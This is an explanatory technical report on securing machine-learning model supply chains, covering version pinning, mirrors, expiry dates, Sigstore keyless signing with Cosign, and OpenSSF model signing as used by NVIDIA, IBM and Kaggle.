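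An approval can also become wrong as more is learned about the model. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious code in two models that had passed Hugging Face's scan. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates from screenshots that they had been online for more than eight months. The files were deliberately damaged in a way that made the scanner report an error but miss the dangerous instructions. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed both and improved the scanner. An organisation that had approved either model because of its clean scan would have needed to rescan its own copy with the improved scanner to detect the malicious code.

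Organisations do not publish their allow-lists, so the best evidence on outdated approvals comes from public code. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22.1% of the models flagged as unsafe still appeared in projects on GitHub. They also found flagged models in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 Spaces, and counted 419 models that other developers had made by fine-tuning a flagged one. A reference in code shows that the flag had not led anyone to remove the model, though it doesn't show whether the developer chose the model before or after the flag appeared.

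One of their examples is a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A public database had flagged it because its pickle file could run code. It had over 655,000 downloads, and the researchers found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories. Developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which inherited the risky format, and five repositories distributed it inside container images. If the hospital deleted this model from its list, it might still run the same weights in a container or under the name of a fine-tuned version. To remove a model completely, the hospital needs a record of what each approved artifact contains and which model it derives from.

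### Pinning and what it costs

Four remedies are in common use, and each of them protects against only some of these changes.

| What changes | Pinning to a commit or digest | Keeping a copy in a mirror | Expiry dates | Repeated ownership checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes over the account name | Keeps out the stranger's files | Keeps out the stranger's files | Help at the next review | Usually detect it, with a delay |
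| The same owner uploads harmful files | Keeps them out | Keeps them out | Help at the next review | No effect |
| Researchers find a flaw in the approved version | Preserves the flaw | Preserves the flaw | Prompt a new look | No effect |
| The publisher deletes the approved version | The download fails | The copy survives | No effect | Give notice |
| A temporary exception is no longer needed | No effect | No effect | Remove it | No effect |

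Pinning protects against a change of owner because Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, computes a commit's hash from the files and their history. A stranger who takes over DentalAI's name starts with an empty repository that lacks the approved commit, so a pinned download fails. If the stranger had saved the original repository and uploaded it with its history, the pinned download would succeed but return the original files. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially advises always pinning a revision.

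The pin must be a full commit hash, not a branch or tag, and any second repository that supplies Python code must be pinned the same way. One unpinned reference is enough to bring in the wrong version, so Saraf and Balassiano advise organisations to search their code for every model name, including those in default settings and comments.

Pinning fixes only what is in the repository. The fake privacy filter's script fetched a command from an outside site, so a user who had pinned the script would still have run whatever command the attackers had put there that day.

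Models that run on a provider's servers have the same problem with names. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists unpinned model names as a common fault in software that uses language models. The provider can change the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters behind a general name such as "gpt-4o" without notice, whereas a dated name stays with one version. The paper recommends recording the exact version with each run and treating an upgrade like any other software change, with its own approval.

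The main drawback of pinning is that it also blocks fixes. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) sorted the messages developers attach to changes in language-model repositories. The changes included corrections to settings such as maximum input length, updates to required software and changes of licence. A pinned copy misses all of these, so if a publisher corrects a wrong length limit, the hospital's copy may go on cutting off long clinical notes.

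No study seems to have measured how often a pinned model misses a security fix. Missing one probably matters little for safetensors weights, which contain no program to repair, and more for repositories with their own Python code. Old versions of the surrounding software are a larger danger. Gu and colleagues examined 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two other platforms, and 139,475 (14%) ran outdated development kits with known flaws that let an attacker run code. The study does not show how many developers had pinned the old version on purpose and how many had stopped maintaining the application. An organisation that pins a whole container image, including the model and all its software, takes on this risk for every component.

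Pinned versions can also disappear. If the publisher deletes the repository or the account, a request for the approved commit fails, and a new server that needs the model can't start. Engineers under pressure may then be tempted to remove the pin to see whether the model loads without it. If a stranger has taken over the name, removing the pin lets in any harmful files they have uploaded. A copy in the hospital's own mirror avoids this.

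Such a copy protects the hospital only if it doesn't update automatically. A script that fetches the newest version of every approved model each night would have copied Mir2k's altered templates within a day. But a copy that never changes stays available after Hugging Face has removed the original as malware, so the hospital has to rescan its stored files whenever its scanners improve and check its list against new reports of malicious models. Both jobs can run automatically, and neither requires anyone to remember why a model was approved.

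### Expiry dates and ownership checks

An expiry date ends an approval unless someone renews it. If the hospital has approved 60 models and each approval lasts 90 days, its security team must do about 240 reviews a year, or nearly five a week. A takeover at a random moment in the 90 days would go unnoticed for 45 days on average. Mir2k went from its first upload to the altered templates in 12 days, and the fake privacy filter reached the top of the rankings in under 18 hours. To review every model within 12 days, the team would have to do about 1,800 reviews a year, and most of them would find nothing. People who do that many reviews are likely to start renewing approvals without checking the models.

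Expiry dates are therefore a poor defence against attacks, but they work well against neglect. They remove unused models from the list and make someone check regularly whether the pinned version lacks an important fix. They are most useful for exceptions. If the hospital's administrator had opened huggingface.co with a rule that ended on Friday evening, access would have closed automatically, and a developer who still needed it would have had to ask again.

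The hospital also has to decide what happens when an approval expires. If expiry stops a program that doctors are using, administrators will soon set all the expiry dates far in the future. A milder rule lets existing installations keep running from the stored copy but blocks new ones until someone has reviewed the model. This rule should not apply to models reported as malicious, which the hospital needs to shut down at once.

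Ownership checks take less work because a program can request every approved name each day and record the response. A 404 error means the model is gone and its name may be available for someone else to register, so the program should suspend the entry. A redirect means the model has moved. Legit Security recommends replacing the old name with the new one, but the hospital should first confirm the move with the publisher, since the new account may belong to a company it has never assessed.

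Like a scan for missing authors, a program that checks only for errors and redirects will miss a stranger who takes the name between two checks, because it gets a normal response both times. Also checking that the approved commit still exists under that name would expose a stranger who had started a new repository, but not one who had uploaded the original history and added a harmful commit on top. Ownership checks also cannot detect a thief who uses the publisher's account, or an owner like Mir2k who planned the attack from the beginning.

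For a system that handles patient records, the hospital should start with a pinned version and its own stored copy, which keep out a new owner's files and an old owner's changes. Daily ownership checks are mainly useful for the looser entries that let developers experiment, which still admit models by name. For the pinned systems, someone needs to read the publisher's later changes and decide which ones are worth retesting for.

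## How does keyless signing with Sigstore identify a publisher?

A pinned digest covers one version of a file, so the hospital has to approve every update separately. A signature can link all of a publisher's versions to one name. Suppose a company called Acme makes the program that runs the hospital's models and publishes it as a container image. If the hospital can recognise Acme's signature, it can check that each new image came from Acme before testing it.

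With the traditional method, Acme creates a private key, keeps it secret for years and gives customers the matching public key. If Acme loses the private key, it can't sign updates that customers will accept. If a thief copies it, the thief can sign as Acme until every customer learns of the theft and stops trusting the key. Certificates for these keys typically last for years, and Sigstore notes that the publisher has to re-sign all its old files before the certificates expire.

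Customers also have to find the right public key. A key is a long string of characters that doesn't identify its owner, according to Chainguard's *An Introduction to Cosign*. If Acme puts the key on its download page, an attacker who can replace the image there can replace the key too. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) lists older ways of linking a key to a person, including central authorities, networks of users who vouch for one another, and meeting the keyholder at a conference. This work discouraged developers from signing. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), Kalu, Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which few people signed software unless they had to.

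*Sigstore: Software Signing for Everybody* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022) proposed letting developers sign with a login they already have, such as a Google or GitHub account. The method uses a key that exists for a few minutes and that nobody has to store, which is why people call it "keyless". Sigstore is free and open source, and had recorded more than 2.2 million signatures by the time of the paper.

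### How a publisher signs

An engineer at Acme types `cosign sign` and the address of the image. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, then goes through these steps:

1. Cosign creates a private key and a public key in memory.
2. The engineer logs in through a browser with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The login provider returns an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of who has logged in.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It adds a small signature to prove that it holds the private key.
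4. Fulcio downloads the login provider's own public keys and checks the token with them. It then issues a certificate that contains Acme's public key, the engineer's email address and the name of the login provider.
5. Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key.
6. Cosign sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones. Rekor returns a signed proof of the entry.
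7. Cosign discards the private key, which was never on disk.

The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* documentation. Before issuing it, Fulcio sends a draft to a second public log, which holds only certificates. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, this log returns a signed receipt, which Fulcio includes in the final certificate.

Most publishers sign from an automated build system, where nobody is present to log in. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, can issue a token for the running workflow, which is the script that builds and publishes the image. The signing identity in the certificate is then the workflow's name instead of an email address.

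Cosign stores the signature and certificate next to the image in the registry. For an ordinary file, it puts the signature, the certificate and the proof from Rekor in a separate file called a bundle. Models that consist of many files have their own signing format.

### How a user checks the signature

The hospital doesn't need to find Acme's public key, because the certificate contains it. It does need to know which identity Acme signs with. When the hospital runs `cosign verify`, Cosign checks the following:

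- Fulcio signed the certificate, and the certificate log has a record of it.
- The signature matches the image's digest and the public key in the certificate.
- Rekor has an entry for this signature.
- The signing time falls within the certificate's 10 minutes.
- The identity and the login provider in the certificate are the ones the hospital specified.

Only the comparison of identities connects the signature to Acme, because every other check would succeed for any Sigstore user who had signed the image properly.

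A signature still works after its certificate expires because Cosign checks that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and ignores today's date. Suppose Acme's engineer gets a certificate at 14:00 on 3 March and signs the image at 14:01, and the certificate expires at 14:10. When the hospital installs the image in November, Cosign accepts it, so Acme doesn't have to sign it again.

A thief who somehow recovered the private key on 4 March couldn't use it to make a valid signature. Any new signature would get a timestamp from 4 March, well after the certificate had expired. The signer can't choose an earlier time, because a separate server issues and signs the timestamp. Sigstore therefore doesn't need to revoke publishers' keys. In the first version of Rekor, the log itself supplied the time, so an attacker who took over the log could have made late signatures look valid. Sigstore's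 *Rekor v2 GA* describes a new version of the log that relies on a dedicated timestamp service instead.

### Where Cosign gets the keys it trusts

Cosign needs the genuine public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, since an attacker who could substitute false ones could forge everything else Cosign checks. Cosign cannot safely get Fulcio's key from Fulcio's own server, because an intruder there could supply a false one. Sigstore therefore distributes these keys separately through The Update Framework (TUF), a file delivery system that exposes tampering.

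People at different companies and universities hold Sigstore's five top-level root keys offline. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that three of the five must sign before the project can add a new top-level key, so one dishonest keyholder can't add one alone, and the project can continue after losing two keys. Cosign comes with TUF public keys built in, so it can check updates from the first time it runs. A user who installed a fake copy of Cosign would not have this protection.

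TUF uses four kinds of control file, which Petrov (2026), in *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment*, describes:

- The root file lists the keys that may sign each kind of file, and how many signatures each needs.
- The targets file lists the names, sizes and digests of the files on offer.
- The snapshot file records the current version of the targets file.
- The timestamp file contains the digest of the snapshot, and the server renews it most often.

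The timestamp file expires quickly, so Cosign can detect an attacker who blocks updates and keeps serving old files. The most important file is `trusted_root.json`, which contains the keys of Sigstore's services and the period in which each key is valid. If someone stole Fulcio's key on 1 June, Sigstore could publish a new file that ended the key's validity on that date. Cosign would then reject the thief's signatures but still accept those from May.

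### A container check with Cosign

Suppose Acme signs its images from a GitHub Actions workflow. The hospital can then check one with the command below. Chainguard, a company that publishes container images, tells its own customers to use the same two options:

```
cosign verify registry.acme.example/runner \
  --certificate-identity=https://github.com/acme/runner/.github/workflows/release.yaml@refs/heads/main \
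  --certificate-oidc-issuer=https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
```

The issuer is the service that authenticated the signer, here GitHub Actions. The identity consists of the GitHub account (`acme`), the repository (`runner`), the workflow file (`release.yaml`) and the branch (`main`). The check would fail if another workflow in the same repository had signed the image, or if this workflow had signed it from a different branch.

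If the check succeeds, Cosign prints what it verified, along with the image's digest, the issuer and the identity. The hospital should then start the image by that digest rather than by the name in the command, because Acme can point that name to another image.

When a person signs, the identity is an email address and the issuer is the address of the login service, such as accounts.google.com. GitHub has two easily confused issuers. A workflow's certificate has the one in the command above, and the certificate of a person who logs in with GitHub has github.com/login/oauth. According to Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*, that person's identity is their email address, not their GitHub username. Someone who checks for the wrong issuer or identity will see a genuine signature fail, and may loosen the check until it passes.

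### Patterns that match too much

Acme may have dozens of workflows, and listing each one is tedious. Cosign's `--certificate-identity-regexp` option instead accepts a regular expression, a pattern that can match many identities. The pattern can match any part of an identity unless it includes special characters to prevent this. The table shows which signers different patterns accept if the issuer is GitHub Actions.

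| Identity check | Acme's release workflow | Acme's other workflows | An account called acme-other | A stranger's branch called github.com/acme/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `github.com/acme` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `github.com/acme/` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| `^https://github\.com/acme` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| `^https://github\.com/acme/` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
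| The full identity, with no pattern | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The pattern `github.com/acme` also matches "github.com/acme-other", and anyone can open a GitHub account with such a name. A slash at the end of the pattern prevents this. A safe pattern also needs `^` at the start, which requires the match to begin at the start of the identity. Without it, a stranger could put Acme's name in a branch name, which appears at the end of the identity. Sigstore's guide for end users includes both the `^` and the final slash.

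Even the safe pattern accepts every workflow in every repository that Acme owns, on every branch. An intern who can edit a test script for Acme's website could sign an image that the hospital would accept. For a system that handles patient records, specifying the full identity is better, even though it takes more typing.

The loosest pattern is `.*`, which matches everything. A preview version of Sigstore's quickstart used it for both the identity and the issuer to keep the example short. With these settings, Cosign confirms only that someone signed the image. An attacker can open a free account, sign malware under their own name and pass, so the check gives the hospital no reason to trust the file.

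A correct pattern is also useless if the software ignores it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-29778* (2025), Kyverno, a program that applies rules to Kubernetes clusters, was ignoring the identity and issuer patterns in keyless checks in March 2025, so a cluster could run software that the wrong person had signed.

Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* describes a similar flaw that Cosign had in 2026. An attacker could supply a bundle in the old format with a bare public key instead of a certificate. Cosign then checked the signature against that key, skipped the identity check and printed "Verified OK". The flaw affected ordinary files, which could include model weights, but not container images. Cosign 3.1.3 and 2.6.5 fix it.

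GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* describes another flaw, published in January 2026, that let Cosign accept a Rekor entry belonging to a different file. A signer could have used this to keep a signature out of the public log. These flaws don't show that the method is unsound, but an organisation has to update its verification tools like any other security software. It should also test that they reject a file signed by someone else.

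### What an identity is worth

If Sigstore and the login provider are working properly, a signature proves that the signer had logged in with a particular identity at a particular time. According to Sigstore, the signature doesn't prove that the person was entitled to use the account, that they should have signed the file, or that the file is any good.

The hospital therefore needs separate evidence that the GitHub account "acme" belongs to the Acme it does business with. A stranger with the account "acme-medical" could also produce valid signatures. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to list their identities somewhere easy to find that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation does this with a table that gives the release manager's email address and the issuer for each signed Python release.

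The description on a model hub is a bad source for the signing identity, because the attackers behind the fake privacy filter could easily have listed their own identity in its description. The hospital should get the identity from Acme's website or from its contract with Acme, and record it before the first download. If the hospital copied the identity from the first signature it saw, it could detect a later change of signer, but it could not tell whether the first signer was the right one.

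An email address usually belongs to one employee, so the hospital has to change its settings when Acme appoints a new release manager. A workflow name can stay the same for years, but anyone who can edit that workflow can sign as Acme. An attacker who takes over the account behind either one can produce signatures that pass every check.

An intruder in Google's login system could sign as any Google user, and one in GitHub's could sign as any workflow. The hospital limits this risk to Acme's provider by specifying the issuer. It can't tell from a certificate how well Acme protects its account. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for everyone who signs, but OIDC provides no way to check whether an account uses it.

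Users must also trust Fulcio, because someone who controlled it could issue certificates in anybody's name. One of the 17 security practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disliked Fulcio's role for this reason. The practitioner's company was considering OpenPubkey, which ties signatures directly to the login provider without a certificate authority. This removes one party that could fail, but users still have to trust the login provider.

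### Who watches the logs?

The public logs are Sigstore's main defence against false certificates. Cosign rejects a certificate that isn't in the certificate log, so an attacker who tricks Fulcio into issuing one in Acme's name has to leave a public record. But Fulcio doesn't monitor the log, and Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no outsiders monitor it.

Acme is best placed to look for misuse of its own identity. If it released images on 3 March and 10 April, but Rekor has an entry from its release workflow on 20 March, something is wrong. The hospital can't check for this, because it doesn't know when Acme meant to release anything. Sigstore offers a free tool, rekor-monitor, that searches new entries for a given email address or workflow.

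Someone also has to check the logs for tampering. Rekor combines the hashes of all its entries into a tree with a single hash at the top, which changes if anyone alters an entry. It signs this top hash at regular intervals. Monitors keep the signed hashes and compare them to detect whether Rekor has removed an entry or shown different versions of the log to different people.

One practitioner in Kalu and colleagues' interviews called monitoring a burden. It may have become harder to avoid, because the new version of Rekor has no search index. Until Sigstore launches the separate search service it plans, a publisher who only looked up its own signatures occasionally has to run a monitor instead.

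A forged signature is also found only after it has been made. One found on 20 March continues to verify until customers act. The certificate has already expired, so there is nothing to revoke. Instead, Acme has to tell its customers the digest of the bad image, and the hospital has to add that digest to a list of files it refuses.

The logs reduce signers' privacy. Before a person signs, Cosign warns that their details will go into a permanent public record and asks for confirmation. Chainguard points out that the signer's email address will stay visible in Rekor. Entries from a build workflow reveal the account, repository and branch names and the time of each release. Rekor receives the file's digest, not the file, so the contents stay private. But if the hospital signed its own model from a repository called "sepsis-prediction-trial", anyone could learn of the project and how often its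 staff updated it.

Six of the 17 practitioners mentioned problems with the log, most often that a public record didn't suit their private software. A company that only wants to keep its employees' email addresses out of the log can sign from a workflow or a shared account. If it also needs to keep its project names secret, it needs its own log.

### Private instances and offline checks

An organisation can run its own copies of Fulcio, Rekor and the certificate log. The hospital doesn't need its own copies to check Acme's images, because Acme signs them through the public service. It might want them for its own signatures, for example to mark the models that its security team has approved for the internal mirror.

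Petrov set up a private Sigstore instance on an isolated network in 2026. Installing the servers caused few problems, but distributing the keys to the machines that had to verify signatures was hard. Cosign looked for a configuration file with a version number in its name, and the file he had generated had none. His TUF server's command-line tool also recorded digests computed with a method that Cosign doesn't support. After he solved both problems, Kyverno still blocked a container with a valid signature because it required a separate file for each key. He had to change Kyverno's code, and the project has since adopted the change.

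This is one engineer's experience with one combination of tools, but the interviews support it. Only two of the 17 practitioners had successfully deployed a private instance, and others complained of thin documentation and a lack of people to ask. Some had considered a private instance because the public service limits how many signatures a user can make in a given time, and the limit was too low for one large company.

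Whoever runs the hospital's private Fulcio instance can issue a certificate in any employee's name, and outsiders can't read the log to detect it. The hospital should therefore have someone who doesn't administer the servers monitor the log.

Cosign can check a signature without contacting Sigstore's servers because a bundle contains the certificate, the signature and Rekor's signed proof. For a container, an administrator can use `cosign save` on a connected machine to write the image and its signatures to a folder, then carry the folder and a copy of `trusted_root.json` to the isolated network. The administrator can then verify the image there by adding `--offline`, `--local-image` and `--trusted-root` to the usual command, as described in Sigstore's instructions. The command must still include the identity and issuer, as it does online.

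If Sigstore withdraws a stolen Fulcio key, however, an isolated machine will keep accepting the thief's signatures until someone copies over a new `trusted_root.json`. The hospital could replace the file each time it imports new images, because that is when a forged signature would arrive.

### Versions in use and where users struggle

Cosign 3 uses the new bundle format by default, and version 3.1.3 can still verify signatures in the old one. Rekor v2, the new version of Sigstore's transparency log, has been generally available since October 2025. It runs alongside the first version, which Sigstore now only maintains and will close to new entries after a year's notice. NVIDIA uses the new log by default for AICR, one of its open-source projects, according to its *Rekor v2 Signing*. Cosign releases before 2.6.0 can't verify entries in the new log, so an organisation should update the machines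 that check signatures before those that make them. The new log's address will change from time to time. Cosign gets the new address through TUF, but a script with a fixed address will stop working.

Practitioners generally find signing easy. Eight of the 17 interviewed praised Sigstore's ease of use, and six had not signed at all before moving to it. The researchers found many of the interviewees through people who organise a cloud software conference and help run another supply-chain security project, so the group is probably more skilled and more favourable to Sigstore than most developers.

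In the later study, Kalu and colleagues examined about 3,900 problem reports and requests on GitHub for five signing systems, from November 2021 to November 2025. They classed 76% as concerning usability, using a language model for most of the sorting. In a test on 80 reports, its labels nearly always matched people's on whether a report was about usability, but matched on only 62.5% of the detailed themes, so the overall count is more reliable than the breakdown by theme.

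The study concludes that keyless systems have moved much of the difficulty from managing keys to writing policies and verifying signatures. In Cosign's reports, verification came up as often as signing. One report pointed out that the verification documentation omitted the identity and issuer options, which keyless checks require. Another, about a competing tool, Notation, described a check that failed without showing which rule the signature had broken.

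The monthly number of reports about Cosign fell by an average of 3.75% a month, or about 84% over the four years. Reports about Fulcio and Rekor fell even faster. Better tools and documentation may be the reason, but the number would also fall if fewer new users arrived or if people stopped reporting problems. No study seems to have counted how many organisations use overly loose patterns like `github.com/acme` or `.*` in their real checks. People would rarely report this mistake, because it produces no error message.

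## How are models and datasets signed?

A container image has one digest that covers all its parts, so Cosign only needs to sign that digest. A model is usually a folder of separate files, and the weights alone can be hundreds of gigabytes. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template matter just as much as the weights. For example, Mir2k made two models dangerous by rewriting only their chat templates.

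A publisher could sign each file separately, but the hospital would then have to download and check a signature for every file. Even valid signatures wouldn't prove that the files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can mix signed files from different sources. An attacker could combine Acme's newest weights with a faulty tokenizer from an old release, and both signatures would be genuine. Separate signatures also wouldn't reveal a missing file.

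The opposite approach is to pack the whole model into one archive and sign that. Red Hat objects that the publisher would have to sign and distribute the entire archive again after a small configuration change. Anyone who needed only part of the model would also have to download all of it.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a list of all the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) uses this approach in its OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. It announced a stable version of its signing tool in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) and made the format a specification two months later.

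### The layers of an OMS signature

An OMS signature has five layers, from the inside out:

1. **File digests.** The tool computes a digest of each file, with SHA-256 unless the publisher chooses another method.
2. **Manifest.** The tool lists every file's name with its digest.
3. **In-toto statement.** In-toto is a standard way to write claims about software. A statement has a "subject", the thing it describes, and a "predicate", which contains the claim.
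4. **Signing envelope.** The envelope, in a format called DSSE, keeps the statement and its signature together in one file.
5. **Sigstore bundle.** The bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. For keyless signing, this is the certificate from Fulcio and the proof from Rekor. For other methods, it is a public key or a chain of certificates.

The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model and works with any file format. For very large files, the tool can compute digests of one-gigabyte pieces in parallel. In an early test reported in PyPI's *Model Signing*, this cut the time to sign a 14-gigabyte model from 12.2 to 2.1 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors. With only two processors, signing took about two minutes either way.

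Descriptions of the third layer conflict over where it lists the model's files. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the subject as the set of artifacts that the statement applies to. *Model Transparency*, Red Hat's guide to its preview edition of the tool, describes the OMS subject as a list of file paths and digests. But *model_signing*, Sigstore's documentation for version 1.1.1 of the original tool, puts the list of files in the predicate. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a walk-through by hsiangjenli, also puts it there, and says that the tool checks one digest for the whole model in addition.

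The subject in the current format is therefore most likely the whole model, with a single root digest computed from all the file digests. Red Hat's wording matches the guide to version 0.3.0 and is probably left over from it. Both layouts protect the model equally well, because the signature covers every listed file. The difference matters to developers of other software, because a program that looks for a file's digest in the wrong field won't find it. A root digest also lets other documents refer to the model by a single value, which CoSAI suggests doing.

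### Signing and checking a model with three files

Suppose Acme publishes a small model called "triage", which sorts patients' messages by urgency. It has three files, shown here with invented, shortened digests:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | The type and dimensions of the network | 4f1a… |
| `model.safetensors` | The weights | 9c07… |
| `tokenizer.json` | The rules for splitting text | b35e… |

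Acme's engineer runs `model_signing sign triage` and logs in through a browser, as with Cosign. The tool computes the three digests, combines them into a root digest (say d82c…), signs the statement and saves the bundle as `model.sig`. The hospital downloads the folder and the bundle, then runs:

```
model_signing verify triage \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@acme.example \
  --identity_provider https://accounts.google.com
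```

The tool first checks the signature and the identity. It then computes a new manifest from the files on the hospital's disk and compares it with the signed one.

| Change to the hospital's copy | New manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same three entries | Succeeds |
| One byte of `model.safetensors` changes | A different digest for that file | Fails |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | Two entries | Fails |
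| Someone adds `loader.py` | Four entries | Fails |
| Someone edits a file that Acme excluded from the signature | The same three entries | Succeeds |

When Red Hat tried the deletion on one of IBM's Granite models, the message was "Signature mismatch", with no indication of which file was missing. The wording is a little misleading, because the signature was still genuine and only the files had changed. A script can detect the failure more reliably from the program's exit status, which is non-zero after any mismatch, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

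The check for added files is useful because an extra Python file could run code. But a harmless note saved in the folder also makes verification fail, so IBM tells its users to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed anything. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, a programmer can also give the library a list of files to hash, but a check limited to Acme's three files would miss `loader.py`.

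By default, the tool leaves out Git files, such as `.gitattributes`. The publisher can exclude others, such as a README that changes often. When the hospital verifies the model, the tool can read the publisher's hashing settings from the signature, so it may skip the same files even if the hospital didn't choose to. "Verification succeeded" therefore covers only the files in the signed list. Before approving a model, the hospital should open `model.sig` and compare that list with the folder.

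### What each signing option tells the verifier

OMS keeps the same list of files whichever way the publisher signs it. The verifier learns different things from each method:

| Method | What the hospital needs beforehand | What a valid signature shows | Entry in Sigstore's public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless, through public Sigstore | The expected identity and login provider | Someone logged in with that identity signed the model at a known time | Yes |
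| Publisher's own key pair | The public key | Someone with the private key signed it | No |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate | Someone signed it with a key that the authority had certified | No |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate | Someone with the matching private key signed it | No |

A self-signed certificate can include a company's name, but the signer chose that name and nobody else checked it. The certificate is therefore no better than a bare public key at proving who signed, and the hospital has to get either one from a reliable source.

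For models signed with a certificate from an authority, the documented verification command takes a root certificate but has no option to specify the expected signer. If the hospital supplied the root of a commercial authority with thousands of customers, the tool would presumably accept a model signed by any of them. The method is safer with a root that only the publisher uses.

Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* also describes signing with a key in a hardware device, which is harder to steal than a key in a file. The hospital can't tell which kind of key was used, because it checks the signature with an ordinary public key.

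Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default. The publisher has no long-lived key to protect and can use the log to detect a rogue employee who signs a model in its name. A company that already runs its own certificate system may still prefer that system, since its staff know how to manage it and its customers don't need to trust Sigstore.

### NVIDIA's certificate

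NVIDIA uses a company certificate to sign the models in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, which made NGC the first major hub to offer signed models. NVIDIA does use keyless signing, with Sigstore's log, for its AICR project.

NVIDIA signs each version just before publication. The catalogue's website then shows a "Signed" badge, and the command-line tool shows the same information in a column. To check a model, customers download it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the OMS tool with the certificate instead of an identity. NVIDIA also advises them to compare the tool's digest with an expected value when they install it, because a fake verification tool could approve any model.

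The check takes more steps for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. The customer must find out which version of the model the container uses, read that version's name from a file inside the container, and download it again. NVIDIA's instructions apply the signature check to this second copy. The container checks its own copy with checksums, which can detect a damaged download but don't by themselves establish who published the model.

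NVIDIA gives Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, as an example of a signed model. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this version. A customer who wanted proof that the weights hadn't changed since leaving Meta would also need a signature from Meta.

The customer downloads the certificate from NVIDIA's server, so an intruder who controlled NVIDIA's download servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The hospital can guard against this by downloading the certificate once, confirming its digest with NVIDIA through another channel, and reusing the stored copy. It can then verify models on an isolated network, without Sigstore's keys or log.

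If a thief copied NVIDIA's private key and signed a harmful model, no entry would appear in a public log, and NVIDIA might not find out until a customer reported the model. The model's name wouldn't help anyone detect the forgery, because the thief could choose a plausible one.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

IBM signs Granite models with the keyless method. The signing identity is a shared address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, so customers don't have to change their settings when an employee leaves. IBM still labels the feature experimental and warns that later versions may not be compatible.

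Google's Kaggle has tried signing models on the hub itself. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle, but the details it gives are of a prototype, so it doesn't show that Kaggle signs all its models. In the prototype, authors upload models as usual, and Kaggle signs them in the background with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result.

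Signing at upload, as in Kaggle's design, takes almost no effort from authors, which matters because few people sign software voluntarily. But it gives weaker protection than signing before the upload. In Kaggle's design, the hub is also the login provider, so an intruder with enough access could alter a model and sign it again in the author's name. The design therefore doesn't completely remove the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, as CoSAI argues model signing does. The false signature would appear in Sigstore's log, but the author would have to monitor the log to notice it. Signing at upload also can't detect changes that an insider made between training and upload.

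Hugging Face does not appear to display or check OMS signatures. Its *Signing commits with GPG* instead describes how developers can sign individual changes to a repository with a traditional GPG key. This addresses a weakness of Git, which lets anyone put any name on a change. The signature is stored in the repository's history, so a user who copies only the model files loses it.

A publisher can still upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, and users can check it themselves. In 2025 Sigstore proposed that hubs verify models on upload and that training software sign a model automatically whenever a developer saves it. Google (2025) also planned to build the library into hubs' upload systems.

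Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models. NVIDIA and IBM give no figures, and a count on Hugging Face is difficult because the site doesn't check signatures. The share is probably very small, because Hugging Face has over three million public model repositories and leaves signing to their owners. If the hospital accepted only signed models, it would have to refuse most of what its developers request. It could require signatures from publishers known to provide them, and rely on its own tests and digests for the rest.

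### Would a published hash be enough?

Some developers think signatures are unnecessary because publishers could just post a hash (a digest) of each model. Mistral, a French AI company, has released models through magnet links, which contain a hash that file-sharing software uses to check the download. Publishers can also post a single hash for a model with many files, because the OMS tool's `digest` command computes one value for a whole folder.

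A hash detects altered files as well as a signature does, provided the user has the right hash. But an intruder on Acme's download page could replace a posted hash as easily as a public key. Acme could post the hash on a separate website, but the hospital would have to visit that site for every new version and trust that nobody had altered it. With signatures, the hospital records Acme's identity once, and a script can check every later release against it.

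An intruder could also show the hospital a false hash while everyone else saw the correct one. With Sigstore, a thief with access to Acme's account could still sign a special version for the hospital, but the signature would have to appear in Sigstore's public log, where Acme could find it. A hash on a website leaves no such record, and neither does a signature made with NVIDIA's type of certificate. Google argues that the log prevents these targeted attacks, so that every user gets the same model, but this slightly overstates the protection.

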